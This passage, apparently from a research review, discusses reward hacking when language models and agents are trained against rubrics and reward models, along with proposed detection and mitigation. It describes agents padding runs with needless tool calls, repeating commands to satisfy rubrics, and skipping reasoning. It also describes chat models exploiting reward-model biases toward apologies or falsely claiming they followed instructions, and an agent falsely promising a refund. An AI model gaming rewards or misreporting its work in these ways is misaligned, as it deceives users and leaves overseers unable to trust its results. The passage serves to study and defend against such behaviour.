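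That is an improvement, but stopping training in time would have helped more. The ordinary model peaked at 67.5% and ended near 46%, while the versions with dropout ended near 53%. Dropout also seems risky for a criterion that guards against irreversible harm. Whenever dropout removed the hotel rubric's cancellation rule, Run A would lose no points for breaking it.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write them without it:

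gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in a rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the model's errors.

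There is less evidence from agents. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent can satisfy a requirement for repeated attempts at a fix by running the same test command several times. It adds automatic checks on each tool call that can only subtract reward, so the agent can't gain reward by passing them. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents for safety, deducts 0.6 when the agent provides no reasoning, because skipping it could be a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

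*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) is more reassuring. It compared samples of work from models, including agents, before and after training on expert-written rubrics, and found no systematic loss of quality. The carefully written criteria may well explain this, but reading samples is a less sensitive test than tracking a stronger judge's scores throughout training.

### Learned tastes for length and effort

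A reward model trained on preferences can learn to favour anything that preferred runs tend to have. Suppose it adds 0.2 to a run's score for every tool call. An agent can then raise its score by 2 by making ten extra calls. Against an equally good run without those calls, its chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model rises from 50% to 88%.

The judges in Plan-RewardBench rewarded needless tool calls and futile retries, which suggests they have such biases. Wang and colleagues call the first "effort bias" and warn that agents could exploit it by padding their runs with irrelevant calls. An agent could also learn to repeat a failed booking call unchanged because the repetition looks like persistence. But Wang and colleagues measured both biases on fixed pairs and trained no agent against these judges, so it is still only a prediction that agents would learn to exploit them.

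The benchmark could also miss a reward model's bias towards long runs, because its builders tried to match the runs in each pair for length. Even a strong bias does little to lower the model's accuracy when both runs are equally long, but an agent in training can exploit it by making its runs longer.

Chat models in training have exploited biases that their reward models had learned. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The chat model exploited this until training collapsed. In Liu and Wang's experiments with a pairwise reward model, the chat model learned to claim that it had followed its instructions. A similar claim from an agent would resemble Run A's promise of a refund.

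*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes continually updating the reward model as the internal states of the model in training change, so that a fixed pattern doesn't keep getting high rewards. For tool use, a developer could also subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each call. The penalty would need to be small, or the agent might get a higher reward by skipping the refund lookup. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a further problem in research agents, which it calls tool-call hacking, where an agent's tool calls influence the sources of information behind its later rewards.

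### Adding runs from optimised agents

Benchmark builders could add runs from agents trained against a reward model. They would save copies of each agent during training and run every copy on the same tasks. Human annotators would then label the runs, especially those where the reward model's score had risen but the outcome hadn't improved. Comparing a reward model's accuracy on runs from successive copies would show whether it becomes less accurate as the agent learns.

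Runs that exploit one reward model might not fool another, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. Although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many wrong passes as GPT-OSS-120B, the two judges made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Runs from an agent trained against a weak judge could therefore provide hard cases for testing a strong one. Such a test would still miss any exploit that works only on the reward model being tested, so a good score would not replace monitoring during training.

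*CriticHack* (2026) comes close to this kind of test, but for robots. It evaluates reward models that judge images: it trains robot policies against them, then compares the results with measurements from a simulator. It also predicts, before training, which behaviour the reward will amplify. A version for tool use could start with simulated customer service, where the final state of the database shows whether the agent wrongly cancelled a booking, even if its closing message is convincing.
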